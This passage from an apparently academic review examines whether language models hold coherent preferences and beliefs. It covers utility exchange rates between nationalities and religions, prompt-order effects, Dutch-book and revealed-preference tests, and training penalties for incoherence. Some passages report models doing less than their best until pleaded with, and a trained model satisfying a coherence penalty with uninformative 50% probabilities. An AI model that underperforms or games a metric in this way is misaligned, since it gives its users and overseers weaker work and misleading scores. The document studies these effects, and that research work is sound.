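| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

One Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives under the original wording and 1.7 under the new one. For atheists and Christians, the figure fell from 5.9 to 1.4. By the formula above, the new wording removed about 70% of the utility gap in the first case and 80% in the second, but the order of the groups stayed the same.

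The critic suggests that models may read the original question as being about news. Hearing that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good news, because malaria is common there. Hearing the same about someone in the United States is more worrying, because it may mean an outbreak. A person who values both lives equally could still prefer the news from Nigeria.

Mazeika replied that the model was meant to treat each statement as news and judge the world it implies. Spelling out the deaths changes the implied world, so the utilities should not be expected to match exactly. Terminal illness occurs everywhere, so a report of it, unlike a report of malaria, gives the model no surprising information about a country. Mazeika also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

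Later in the exchange, Mazeika argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die" makes it clear that only one group can be saved. The critic answered that the published code appeared to use a version without that phrase, and that Mazeika's argument contradicted the earlier reply. If the original question is about news, the two wordings are different questions, so different answers are not inconsistent, but the ratios don't measure how much the model values a life. If the original question is about whom to save, the ratios do measure that, but rewording the same choice changes them by a factor of about four.

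Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes and found that utilities hardly changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. They measured the effect by correlating the utilities, and the correlation was high throughout for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But the correlation across a varied list can be high even when the ranking of similar items changes a lot. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording shifts each one at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. The old and new utilities then have a correlation of 0.96, yet two outcomes that were 0.3 apart swap order about a quarter of the time.

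The critic asked GPT-4o mini to choose between \$30 and saving a Muslim from terminal illness. With the options in one order, the model had a 68% chance of choosing the money. In the other order, it had a more than 99.9% chance of choosing to save the person. Sometimes even an identical prompt gave different results. Mazeika tried the prompt, and the model chose the person more than 95% of the time. The critic then repeated it and got about 60% for the money on some occasions and 90% for the person on others.

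### Allowing a neutral answer

The original prompt also gave models no way to say that they value the groups equally. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison, in both directions and three times each. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others.

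The two scales support different readings of the same model. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to the format of the question. But a neutral answer depends on the format too. Companies train models to be careful about nationality, so a model might choose "No preference" because it is the acceptable answer, yet still favor one country when it has to act. Unequal numbers would be a better test, because a model that values all lives equally should prefer saving 101 people in either country to saving 100 in the other. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their four-point results don't show whether the bias is as large as Mazeika and colleagues reported.

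Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested neutral answers more widely, with 24 models and 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values matters more. For what they call revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflict, although the models only read about these situations rather than acting in them. In some versions, a model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

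When models could give neutral answers about abstract values, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers and ranked the values using the remaining ones. They then used a rank correlation to compare this ranking with the one from the dilemmas. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

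| Neutral answers allowed | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither test | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| For abstract values only | Higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tests | Near zero or negative for many models |

When a model has to choose between two values it can't rank, its answer adds noise to the ranking. If it is allowed to abstain, most of the remaining comparisons reflect a clear preference, and these predict its choices in the dilemmas much better.

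The collapse in correlation when models can abstain in both tests is harder to interpret. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and if a model is neutral on 95% of them, only about six pairs are left to rank all the values. A correlation near zero may then be due to too little data rather than the model saying one thing and doing another. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping neutral answers affects their results, and recommend that future studies model those answers explicitly.

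"Equal Preference" and "Depends" also mean different things. Someone who says that truthfulness and privacy matter equally has ranked them as equal, while someone who says it depends may have a clear preference in every actual case but need facts that the question leaves out. A model forced to choose has to fill in those facts, and it may fill them in differently each time.

### Hotel rooms and their guests

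Facts supplied in the question can have a large effect on a model's choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three models to book hotel rooms in Hong Kong for a user. Each of 240 questions offered two rooms that differed in price and in features such as the view and access to the hotel's club. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature and each extra dollar affected a model's decision. They then divided the effect of a feature by the effect of a dollar to get the model's *willingness to pay* for that feature.

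Changes to the prompt that should have made no difference affected some models more than others. When the two rooms swapped places, the value of a harbour view fell from HK\$511 to HK\$193 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from HK\$264 to HK\$241 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Paraphrasing the questions also had little effect on Gemini, more on GPT-4o and most on Llama, for which the values of some features became negative.

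Changes to the description of the guest had a much larger effect. With no information about the guest, Gemini valued club access at HK\$849. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything and who wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, the figure rose to HK\$92,562, although no room cost more than HK\$3,200. That figure is not an amount Gemini would have spent. The value of every feature rose at least 26-fold, as would happen if price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, because the researchers calculate each value by dividing by the estimated effect of price. When the guest was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room.

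These shifts are far larger than the ones caused by paraphrasing, but they are much less worrying. The prompt described a different guest, and a good travel agent would also treat the two guests differently. One utility function can cover both cases if it depends on who is travelling and who pays.

Other changes are harder to classify. Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the club by leaving out the breakfast and evening cocktails, and its value fell by about half. They also added a passage about the harbour view that mentioned beautiful sunsets and the boats of famous people, and the view became about twice as valuable to Gemini and more than four times as valuable to the other two models. They call this an effect of positive framing and warn that hotels could exploit it. But the longer descriptions also give the models information. Cocktails are a reason to want club access,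 and a model that had not assumed they were included should value the club more after reading about them.

A study can separate the effects of circumstances from artifacts of how the question is put by varying the two independently. *Social Priors* (2026) uses 60 core tasks, half creative and half tedious, and presents each in several versions that differ only in who benefits. For example, a user may need the result, or nobody may ever read it. Every pair appears in both orders, and the model can opt out of both tasks. This design makes it possible to distinguish a preference that depends on who benefits from a preference for the first option.

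### Answers from different characters

The prompt in the hotel study describes the user as a business traveller. A prompt can also assign the model an identity. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician and then fitted utilities to its choices. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13.

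Models can also answer as a character that nobody specified. The LessWrong critic found that GPT-4o mini valued years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and even less for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture". The critic takes this to mean that the model does not automatically read "you" as an AI. A researcher who interprets the first answer as AI selfishness may be measuring the preferences of an imagined human.

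Khan and colleagues tested a subtler change of role. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, then asked five models to compare the two versions as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly affected preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions, including long-term versus short-term thinking. Khan and colleagues call these changes of role trivial, since all three roles should agree on what makes a good letter. But some disagreement may be reasonable, because a manager is looking for a colleague and a coach for a letter that will succeed.

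The models' answers to 180 opinion questions in the same study are harder to defend. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, the answers often changed by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

Playing a role doesn't explain all of a model's choices, either. Wang and colleagues point out that a helpful assistant shouldn't mind tedious work, yet models trained to be helpful assistants avoid it.

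### Why a perfect text predictor changes its answer

Even strong language models can be sensitive to the style of a prompt. Language models first learn by predicting text from many kinds of author. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that if authors disagree and their style is a clue to their views, a model that predicts text perfectly must give the same claim different probabilities in different contexts.

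Suppose half the authors write that a certain tea cures colds, and the other half deny it. Of the believers, 80% write casually and 20% formally. For the deniers, the shares are reversed. If a text is casual, the probability that a believer wrote it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

A perfect predictor will therefore give "the tea cures colds" a probability of 0.8 after a casual opening and 0.2 after a formal one. In general, if a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of each group writes in its typical style, the two probabilities differ by $\rho$, which is 0.6 here.

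If we treat these probabilities as the model's beliefs about the tea, a trader can make a Dutch book against the model. In a casual conversation, the trader sells the model a ticket for 80 cents that pays \$1 if the tea cures colds. In a formal conversation, the trader buys an identical ticket from the model for 20 cents. The payouts cancel whether or not the tea works, so the trader keeps 60 cents, or 30 cents for each ticket traded.

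The 0.8 is the probability that someone writing casually will say the tea works, and the 0.2 is the probability that someone writing formally will. Both are correct, and the laws of probability allow them to differ because they concern different events, so the difference doesn't mean the model is confused about the tea. Nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against the model on what people will write. The loss arises only when someone treats a prediction about a writer as a belief about the tea.

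Dragonevskiy describes the problem as a mismatch between what training rewards, which is simulating authors, and what users need from an assistant. A user chooses freely whether to write casually, and that choice is no evidence about colds. More data or a larger model would not fix this mismatch, because the training objective never compares answers to the same question in different contexts. But the theorem applies only to training by prediction. Companies train their models further before release, and that training can reward giving the same answer whether or not the question is written casually.

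Measurements of small models fit the theorem but do not confirm it. Dragonevskiy asked four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters about the same claims in Russian, with yes or no answers, and in English, with true or false. A trader who exploited the differences would make a guaranteed profit averaging 2 to 15 cents per dollar staked, depending on the model. Dragonevskiy noticed this pattern only after the planned test for inconsistencies within a single format had found very few. The largest model's inconsistencies were concentrated in uncertain answers, such as those about which of two mountains is higher. Any change of wording may simply shift such answers more easily.

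The same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose some authors rank three options $xyz$, others $yzx$ and others $zxy$, and each group has its own style. A researcher asks a model to choose between $x$ and $y$ in the first group's style, $y$ and $z$ in the second's, and $z$ and $x$ in the third's. If the model predicts every group perfectly, it chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, which is a cycle even though every author's ranking is transitive.

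### Testing within a fixed role

If prompts select among characters, it makes sense to test for consistency only within one character. The researcher would keep the standing instructions, language and answer format the same throughout, and apply the axioms only to those answers. This fits the representation theorems, which are about a single agent's preferences. Pooling a model's answers as Sanders with its answers as Trump will probably produce preference cycles, but these would not show whether either character is coherent.

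People who use a model do not keep to one format, so a test with fixed wording misses inconsistencies they will meet. A travel assistant that values a harbour view at HK\$511 or HK\$193, depending on which room comes first, is unreliable even if it is perfectly consistent within each order.

Someone defending the view that a model is an expected-utility agent could explain away every preference cycle as a change of role, just as they could by redescribing the options. Researchers therefore need evidence of the role besides the inconsistency itself. For example, if a formal prompt makes a model answer as a sceptical doctor, its answers to other medical questions should also become more sceptical.

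A model may take on different roles even when the prompt stays the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes that it could draw a different ranking for each answer. Standing instructions also have limited control over a model's priorities. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its instructions, its choices in the dilemmas often matched that ranking less closely than before. This happened consistently with Claude models.

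The biggest drawback is that the result applies to the role and not to the system that plays it. An actor might play a miser on Monday and a spendthrift on Tuesday. Neither the contrast between the two performances nor a flawless performance as the miser is evidence of whether the actor's own preferences about money are consistent. Predicting what an AI system will do in unfamiliar situations requires knowing which role it will adopt there, and tests within a single role can't establish that.

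It is better to test both within and across roles and to report the results separately. Before the test, the researcher should list the changes that ought not to affect the choice, such as the order of the options or the letters that label them. Any effect they do have counts as an error. Changes in who pays or who benefits may legitimately alter the choice, so the researcher should compare answers only when those facts are the same. The hotel study shows why the list has to come first. A researcher who judged by size alone would take the jump to HK\$92,562 as the worst inconsistency in the data and would hardly notice Llama's HK\$318 change when the rooms swapped places.

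## How is the size of an inconsistency measured, and can it be exploited?

We can't use a HK\$318 change in Llama's valuation of a harbour view to judge whether Llama is more or less coherent than a model with a preference cycle, or than one that assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain. Checking whether each system breaks an axiom doesn't help either, because nearly every real system does.

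In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes graded measures based on representation theorems for finite data. The measures cover stated probabilities, purchases on a budget, and investments whose payoff depends on an uncertain event. Each theorem holds in both directions, so a model whose answers satisfy its condition can't fail any other test of the same kind on those answers.

### The largest guaranteed loss

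In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent's probabilities for a finite set of events obey the laws of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. To measure inconsistency, we treat each probability as the price at which the model must buy or sell a \$1 ticket, and find the set of trades that guarantees a trader the most profit per ticket.

Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. The trader sells it one ticket on each, collects \$1.10, and pays out \$1 whatever the weather. The model loses 10 cents on two tickets, or 0.05 per unit staked, and no other set of trades does better. In general, the largest guaranteed loss is

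$$L(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \leq 1} \ \min_{\omega} \ \sum_i b_i\,(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the number of tickets the trader buys on that event (negative if the trader sells). The term $\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise.

$L(p)$ is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. In the example, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 away from the model's figure. So for beliefs, there is a theorem that covers imperfectly coherent agents by converting their measured inconsistency into a distance from the nearest coherent agent.

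But distance can understate an inconsistency when probabilities are near 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation also has an $L$ of 0.05, but raising a probability from 1% to 6% is a much bigger correction than lowering one from 50% to 45%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a measure in which the trader's profit depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. On this measure, the rain forecast scores 0.010 and the more extreme one scores 0.057.

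### Choices from a budget

The corresponding theorem for preferences is about shopping. Suppose apples cost \$1 and pears \$2, and a shopper spends \$5 on one apple and two pears. Two apples and one pear would have cost only \$4, so the shopper apparently prefers the bundle they bought. The next day, apples cost \$2 and pears \$1, and the shopper spends \$5 on two apples and one pear, although one apple and two pears would have cost \$4. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit is consistent with both purchases.

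A bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases connects the two. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that if $x$ is revealed preferred to $y$, the shopper never buys $y$ when $x$ is strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if it is consistent with maximising some continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good.

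The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how inconsistent the purchases are. We count a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent, and lower $e$ from 1 until the contradiction disappears. The index is the value of $e$ at which this happens, which here is 0.8 because 80% of \$5 is \$4.

The *money pump index* is the profit a trader could make from the shopper's inconsistency, as a share of the shopper's total spending. The trader buys each bundle on the day it costs \$4 and sells it to the shopper on the day it costs \$5. The profit is \$2 and the shopper spends \$10, so the index is 0.2.

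The efficiency index can miss a violation, and the money pump index can jump after a tiny change in what the shopper buys. Suppose both fruits had cost \$1 on the first day. The shopper would have spent \$3, exactly the price of the other bundle. The two purchases still violate GARP, but lowering $e$ by any amount removes the comparison, so the efficiency index is a perfect 1. The money pump index is 0.125, but it would drop to zero if the shopper had bought 1.01 pears on the second day instead of one, because there would be no violation. Andrews favours the efficiency index for training because it changes smoothly, and proves that the misleading perfect score has probability zero when prices are drawn at random. The efficiency index also reflects only the worst violation, so one bad purchase in 25 can lower it as much as a dozen equally bad ones.

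An agent can pass GARP without being an expected-utility agent, because Afriat's theorem is about utility without probabilities. Suppose an investor can buy tickets that pay \$3 if it rains and tickets that pay \$3 if it doesn't. With \$5 to spend, rain tickets at \$2 and dry tickets at \$1, the investor buys two rain tickets and one dry ticket. Assuming that an extra dollar is never worth more to someone richer, this makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Later, with \$50 to spend and the prices reversed, the investor buys ten rain tickets and twenty dry tickets, which makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. These choices satisfy GARP because \$5 could not have bought the larger bundle, but no single probability of rain fits both purchases.

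In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a condition that detects such contradictions. It is the only one of Andrews's three tests that checks beliefs and utilities together. In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied it to a language model.

### When passing means little

A budget test is informative only if an agent without preferences would probably fail it. The economist Stephen Bronars suggested checking this by simulating shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line and counting how many violate GARP. In the fruit example, a violation occurs only if each purchase falls in one particular third of its budget line, so a random shopper fails just one time in nine. Adding budgets makes a random shopper more likely to fail, because each new purchase is compared with all the others.

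With only two goods, the test can't detect intransitivity that appears only among three or more purchases, however many budgets are added, because any longer cycle of purchases contains a contradiction between two of them. Simple rules can also pass the test. For example, a shopper who always spends half the budget on each good satisfies GARP at all prices, whatever the goods are.

### From GPT-3.5 to moral dilemmas

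In the best-known budget test of a language model, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They repeated this 100 times in each of four settings: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The test had high power by Bronars's standard, since 99.9% of random shoppers violated GARP. GPT-3.5 had no violations in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the setting. The table gives average efficiency indices.

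| | Risk | Time | Self or stranger | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The rewording changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" without changing any budget. In the last row, the model picked from a list of eleven points on the budget line. Both changes also lowered people's scores, but by less.

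The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices help explain why the high scores were so fragile. In all four settings, GPT-3.5 gave the first good between 50% and 51% of the weight, and the curvature of the function hardly varied. So it traded its own money against a stranger's in almost the same way as it traded meat against tomatoes, whereas people gave their own money 74% of the weight. GPT-3.5 seems to have applied one formula to the numbers in the question, mostly regardless of what they stood for. When the price format changed, the formula stopped working, and in the self-or-stranger setting the model tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive.

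Later studies found models less consistent. According to Andrews, a 2025 study by Wen found that giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the budget test to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 sets of answers that all met a constraint, for instance that agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with another. The constraint served as a budget, and changing it was like changing the prices.

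None of the models satisfied GARP exactly, which Seror attributes partly to the limited list of options. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers. About two would reach that level by luck, so some of the seven probably do have stable preferences, but the test can't distinguish the other 32 from random choice. One of the seven is Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that may well have passed by luck. Seror's estimates of the seven models' ideal answers also lay close to the middle of the scale. A model that always picked the most neutral set of answers on the list would look consistent even if it had no moral view.

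### Betting against a model's forecasts

Tests of stated probabilities have found incoherence in every model they covered. Paleka and colleagues generated groups of logically related questions about future events and asked each question separately. They counted an inconsistency as a failure if it was at least about as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation tests and 56% of the paraphrase tests built from prediction-market questions. It failed only 24% of the tests involving "and", but those allow a range of answers rather than one exact figure.

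Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest guaranteed loss for fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw 60 days of returns on a share and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of four ranges, and in every combination of them. They asked each question in a new session. The average loss per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral Small 3.2's probabilities coherent therefore required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average.

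Random variation explains little of this for GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that Andrews and Sarkar questioned repeatedly. It gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so averaging the repeats improved its coherence only slightly. Rounding could account for a loss of at most 0.00005.

The prompt mattered more. GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the prompt included advice on how to calculate the forecast or a news headline about the company. It also became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee, and some other irrelevant remarks had much larger effects. One of the largest came from a note saying that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Questions that linked two shares or several days also raised the loss. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of events, since adding events can't lower $L$.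 But Andrews and Sarkar still found a smaller increase when they kept the number of events the same and changed only how closely the events were connected.

When GPT-OSS-120B received all fourteen questions at once, its loss fell almost to zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) reports the same contrast for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. The study used 30 forecasting scenarios, ten for each of three basic rules of probability. When the related questions were asked in separate conversations, a trader could make a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they were asked in the same conversation, this was possible in only three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and one for Gemma.

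Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs to apply them to. The results fit that conclusion, but consistency within a conversation is also easy to achieve. If a model's earlier answer of a 60% chance of rain is still in the conversation, the model only has to subtract to get 40% for no rain.

### Changing a forecast as evidence comes in

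Beliefs can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to rain tomorrow, but also assigns equal probabilities to tonight's weather bulletin changing its forecast to 80% or 40%. Its average future forecast is 60%, so today's forecast is too low by the model's own probabilities.

A trader buys a rain ticket from the model for 50 cents and bets the model 20 cents, at even odds, that the forecast will fall. If the forecast rises, the trader sells the ticket back for 80 cents and loses the bet. If it falls, the trader sells the ticket back for 40 cents and wins the bet. Either way, the trader gains 10 cents.

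Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, work out how much a model can lose in this way. If $D$ is the gap between the current forecast and the average future one (for forecasts with more than two outcomes, the total variation distance), the largest share of its wealth that a trader can be sure of taking is

$$\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

In the example, $D$ is 0.1, so the share is about 9%. Reason and colleagues also define an *incoherence ratio*, which compares the systematic shift in a forecast with how much the forecast varies with the evidence. The ratio is zero for a coherent model. For the rain forecast, it is the square of the 10-point shift divided by the square of the 20-point spread, or 0.25.

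Reason and colleagues applied the ratio to statistical prediction models, not chatbots. In one experiment, eight models had to decide which data to collect next. Two standard formulas for this decision always agree if a model is coherent, but for these models they led to different choices in 26% to 80% of cases. The incoherence ratio was a good guide to how much the formulas were distorted, but it did not predict the loss from a different choice, which depended on the model's accuracy. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet the loss from a disagreement was nearly nine times as large for one as for the other.

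Filbry and colleagues measured how much inconsistency hurts language models' performance in Twenty Questions, where a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, a model judged how well every candidate animal fitted all the answers so far. The researchers compared this with a Bayesian player, which combined the same model's judgements about single answers using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. When the models answered without reasoning first, the Bayesian player's final probability for the correct animal was more than 30 percentage points higher than the models'.

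The models therefore lost a great deal by failing to combine their own judgements consistently, even though no trader was involved. The gap shrank a lot with reasoning turned on, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

### Would the system lose money?

Nobody could trade on the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, and they treat the profits purely as a measure of incoherence. Andrews reports that in 2025 Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper constructed Dutch books and money pumps that exploit language models' probabilities and preferences. Such trades exist, but how much a system would lose to them depends on how a company deploys it.

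A trader can exploit an inconsistency only if the system will trade at the prices it states. Most dealers buy for a little less than they think something is worth and sell for a little more. If a model does this with a margin of $s$ on each side, the trader's guaranteed profit per ticket falls from $L$ to $L - s$, so $L$ is the smallest margin that protects the model from Dutch books. Five cents is enough for the rain forecast. In the study, a margin of 1 cent would have protected GPT-OSS-120B on 94 of the 100 combinations of share and date, while Mistral Small would have needed about 20 cents on average.

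The trades also have to draw on the same money. Someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast loses nothing when another user gets a different answer. But a company whose model quotes prices in thousands of separate conversations pays for all the resulting trades from one account, and the models were least coherent across separate conversations.

They also leave the model without the usual defences. Foresight can block Gustafsson's simple money pump, and Thornley's rule can protect an agent with preferential gaps. But a model that starts each conversation afresh can't remember earlier trades and may have no way of knowing about later ones.

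A loss does not always reveal incoherence, because someone who knows more than the agent can profit even from a coherent one. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in these arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. Suppose a model gives rain a 10% chance and no rain 90%, but the true chance of rain is 50%. A trader who knows this gains an average of 40 cents on each rain ticket, eight times the guaranteed profit per ticket from the incoherent forecast.

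For a system that makes forecasts, inaccuracy will usually be a more serious fault than incoherence. A known theorem, which Dragonevskiy extends, implies that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, in squared distance, lowers the total squared error whatever happens. In the rain example, the improvement is tiny. The error falls from 0.410 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

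### Training the penalty to zero

Andrews suggests using the measures as penalties during training, so that a model learns to give answers that some coherent agent could give. This method doesn't require knowing which answers are right, and a computer can generate as many test questions as the training needs.

Dragonevskiy trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with a penalty for two kinds of Dutch book. One combined bets on a statement and its negation, and the other bets on the same statement in two question formats. The penalty cut the loss on negations about a hundredfold, but two of the four runs achieved this with probabilities that no longer reflected the truth. Dragonevskiy explained that a model can do this by giving every statement a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with one another but not with the facts. A second experiment added a term that rewarded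 accurate probabilities.

| Training | Loss on negations | Loss across formats | Facts right | Chains of inference right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Task only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Task and penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Task, penalty and accuracy term | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also kept the best-scoring saved version of each model, so the accuracy term may not explain all of the recovery. Without the penalty, the term reduced the loss on negations only to 0.118 and did not reduce the loss across formats.

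Training may have removed the cause of the incoherence or only the symptom. A filter that changes 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 after the model has answered removes only the symptom. Dragonevskiy tested such a filter on the untrained model. It raised the share of correct answers by 8.5 percentage points on negation pairs but lowered it by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases. The guarantee about squared error doesn't extend to the share of correct answers. Paleka and colleagues also had mixed results with a forecaster that generated related questions, answered them and reconciled the answers. It became more consistent on the checks they had built into it, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

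The penalised models also became more coherent on transitivity questions, such as whether the first of three mountains is higher than the third, although the penalty never covered these. In a replication with another small model, Phi-3.5, the penalised model's loss was 0.005 on a phrasing of negation it had not seen in training, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty or the accuracy term. But the penalised model's loss was almost exactly zero on the phrasing used in training, so part of what it had learned was specific to that wording.

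Better forecasting may lead to coherence more reliably than the reverse. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and others in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made it more consistent on the checks by Paleka and colleagues, although consistency was not a target. But a low inconsistency score can reflect overconfidence rather than good forecasting. The untrained 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 looked nearly coherent within a single format, but Dragonevskiy found that it was almost certain of nearly everything it said.

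These experiments trained beliefs. A penalty on inconsistent preferences could fall to zero and achieve even less, since that would mean only that some utility function fits all the answers in the test. Andrews stresses that this function could be a terrible one. It might also have no influence on anything else the model does. In 2023, GPT-3.5 almost met the standard with a formula that treated strangers in much the same way as tomatoes. Researchers would have to examine behaviour that the penalty didn't cover to find out whether training had produced an agent that pursues something or only a consistent way of answering budget questions.

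## Do preferences measured by choice guide what a model does elsewhere?

An expected-utility agent uses one utility function for everything it does. If it would rather save sixty elephants than one cockroach, and it prefers less effort to more, it should work harder at a task that saves the elephants than at one that saves the cockroach. If a model is such an agent, utilities fitted to its answers should also predict its behaviour in situations very unlike a forced choice.

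### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this prediction on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They began with forced choices about four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting government policies. For each model and kind of outcome, they fitted Thurstone utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done, holding back 5% of the pairs as a check. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-back choices, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 fits. Many of the comparisons were easy, such as a thousand people against one, but the fits still leave little doubt about which outcomes each model ranks near the top or bottom.

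The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every comparison, a model wrote two entries on the same assignment, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better, reading each pair in both orders and without seeing which outcomes the sponsor would fund.

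The judges declared a tie in just over half of the 8,400 comparisons. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which rules out all but a small average effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant improvement, but this is weaker evidence than the pooled result. Each combination had only about 138 decided comparisons, and after a correction for running 28 tests, the preferred outcome had to win roughly 64% of those comparisons to reach significance.

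Other changes to the prompt did affect the quality of the work.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Preferred outcome, or care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Harmful outcome, or no prize | 40.5% |

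The plea for effort improved the work significantly in 25 of the 28 combinations, and calling the model world-class did so in ten. Zhou and Ackerman had picked tasks on which strong instructions help, so these results don't show how often the plea would help on other kinds of work. They do show that the models could write better entries than they normally did.

### Why the promise might fail

Suppose extra effort costs a model $c$ and raises its chance of winning by $\Delta$, and the model gives a probability of $q$ to the sponsor keeping the promise. The effort is worthwhile if

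$$q\,\Delta\,[u(\text{prize}) - u(\text{no prize})] > c.$$

If effort has no downside, the left side only has to be positive. An expected-utility agent would then do its best whether one life or a thousand were at stake, and the two entries would be equally good. But the plea for effort improved the work a lot, so the model had not been doing its best for either prize. Even the prospect of saving a thousand people produced no better work than a prompt without a prize.

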